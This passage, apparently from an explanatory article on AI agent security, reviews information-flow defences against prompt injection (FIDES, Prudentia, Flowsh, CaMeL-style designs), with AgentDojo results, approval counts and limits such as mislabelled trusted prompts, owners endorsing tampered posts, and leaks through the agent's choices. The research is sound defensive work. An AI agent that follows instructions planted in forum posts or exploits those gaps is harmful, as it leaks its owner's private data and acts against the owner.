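FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the organiser has cancelled the ride. An intruder could change the answer from "no" to "yes", but couldn't use it to pass new instructions to the planner. A policy can therefore accept that answer and reject free text from the same post.

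### The cost in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated user tasks in four environments. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 injections succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent with labels.

The researchers reached that zero by inspecting and reclassifying three attacks on FIDES that the benchmark's automatic scoring had recorded as successful. Across the planners they tested, they did not count an attack as successful if a policy allowed the action, or if the attack altered text without changing what the agent did. Sending Tom to the wrong car park would probably fall into the second group.

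The agents also completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | No protection | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Some of these losses came from the model, because GPT-4o often mixed up the envelopes or opened one without needing to. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models are much more capable than either, so they would probably lose less this way.

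The rule itself caused other losses. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A better model can't prevent those failures, and Costa and colleagues regarded them as intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the same difficulty with agents that have a good reason to follow outside documentation.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The paper also criticizes the usual comparison, which gives the protected agent no human help but lets the unprotected agent take actions that would often need a person's approval in a real product. If neither agent can ask for approval or take actions that need it, the unprotected one does worse. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed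 24.3% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

That comparison is fair for an owner who would otherwise approve each action. It is less persuasive for the many people who turn approval prompts off, because their agent already finishes most tasks without interrupting them. With the limits, it would finish fewer tasks in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

FIDES's guarantee covers where data goes, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent messages Tom only when Maya's inbox contains a hotel booking, any message to him reveals that she has one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that an attacker may be able to leak information efficiently through such choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because preventing such leaks would block nearly every outside action once the agent had read something private.

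### Fewer and better questions

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. It gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid opening an envelope unnecessarily. It can also prompt the owner to endorse a piece of text, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

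With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the AgentDojo tasks it completed (19.2 versus 36.8). It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, it completed 59.1% of tasks, nine percentage points more than FIDES.

Another of their tests used a simulated Reddit, where hostile posts diverted ordinary agents in 36% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. None diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. It also completed more tasks, because the hostile text no longer distracted the planner. But most people who send an agent to a forum want it to read something, and these agents only had to upvote a post or add a comment, which they could do without knowing what any post said.

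*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) extends labels to the command line, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. Flowsh runs the command in isolation and tracks which files and websites the command reads. It holds back any changes to files until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before sending it. If a policy forbids something, Flowsh shows the owner the effect, such as a private document going to an unknown server, instead of a line of code.

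The labels stay with the files between sessions, so a note based on a forum post would still count as untrusted the next morning. This addresses the weakness of using separate sessions alone.

Compared with a permissive sandbox, Flowsh reduced the number of approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-style tasks and 22.5 on a command-line benchmark. Completion rates fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. With no approvals available, none of the 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model produced after the injection. This test is more informative than another low attack success rate because it shows whether the protection works when the attacker already controls the model's output.

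Other work in 2026 relaxes or extends the original designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a sub-agent use tools freely until it reads untrusted data, whereas the dual-LLM pattern never gives the quarantined model any tools. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen and in what order, so that software can check a plan before running it.

Asking people for fewer approvals could make them more careful with the ones that remain. The experiment with paid testers gives some support for this, since people did better early in a session, but even then they missed about five in six dangerous commands. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that a person will stop a harmful action when asked to approve it. They leave the design of clearer approval prompts to future work, though the security of their approach in practice depends a good deal on those prompts.

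### When the label is wrong

Information-flow control works only if data is labeled correctly. Forum posts are an easy case, because the software can treat all of them as untrusted. An altered post then can't make the agent do anything that an unaltered one couldn't, whoever altered it.

Text that an owner or company has chosen to trust is harder to handle. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive through trusted sources, including system prompts and tool descriptions. If an intruder had rewritten one of the prompts for McKinsey's Lilli, a system like FIDES would have labelled the new version as trusted because it came from the usual place. The same would apply to Moltbook's checklist if owners had marked it as trusted so that their agents could follow it.

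Endorsement has a similar weakness. If Maya's agent needs to act on the organiser's post, Prudentia would prompt her to endorse it. Someone who reads the whole post might spot the request for her emails. But Maya knows the organiser, whose name is on the post, and the intruder could have written a less obvious request. If she endorses the post, the agent can act on everything in it without asking her again.

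Costa and colleagues mention a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of text. For an ordinary forum post, the list might contain the author and the site's staff. During the Moltbook exposure, an accurate list for any post would have included everyone with access to the site's public key, but a visiting agent's software had no way to detect this.
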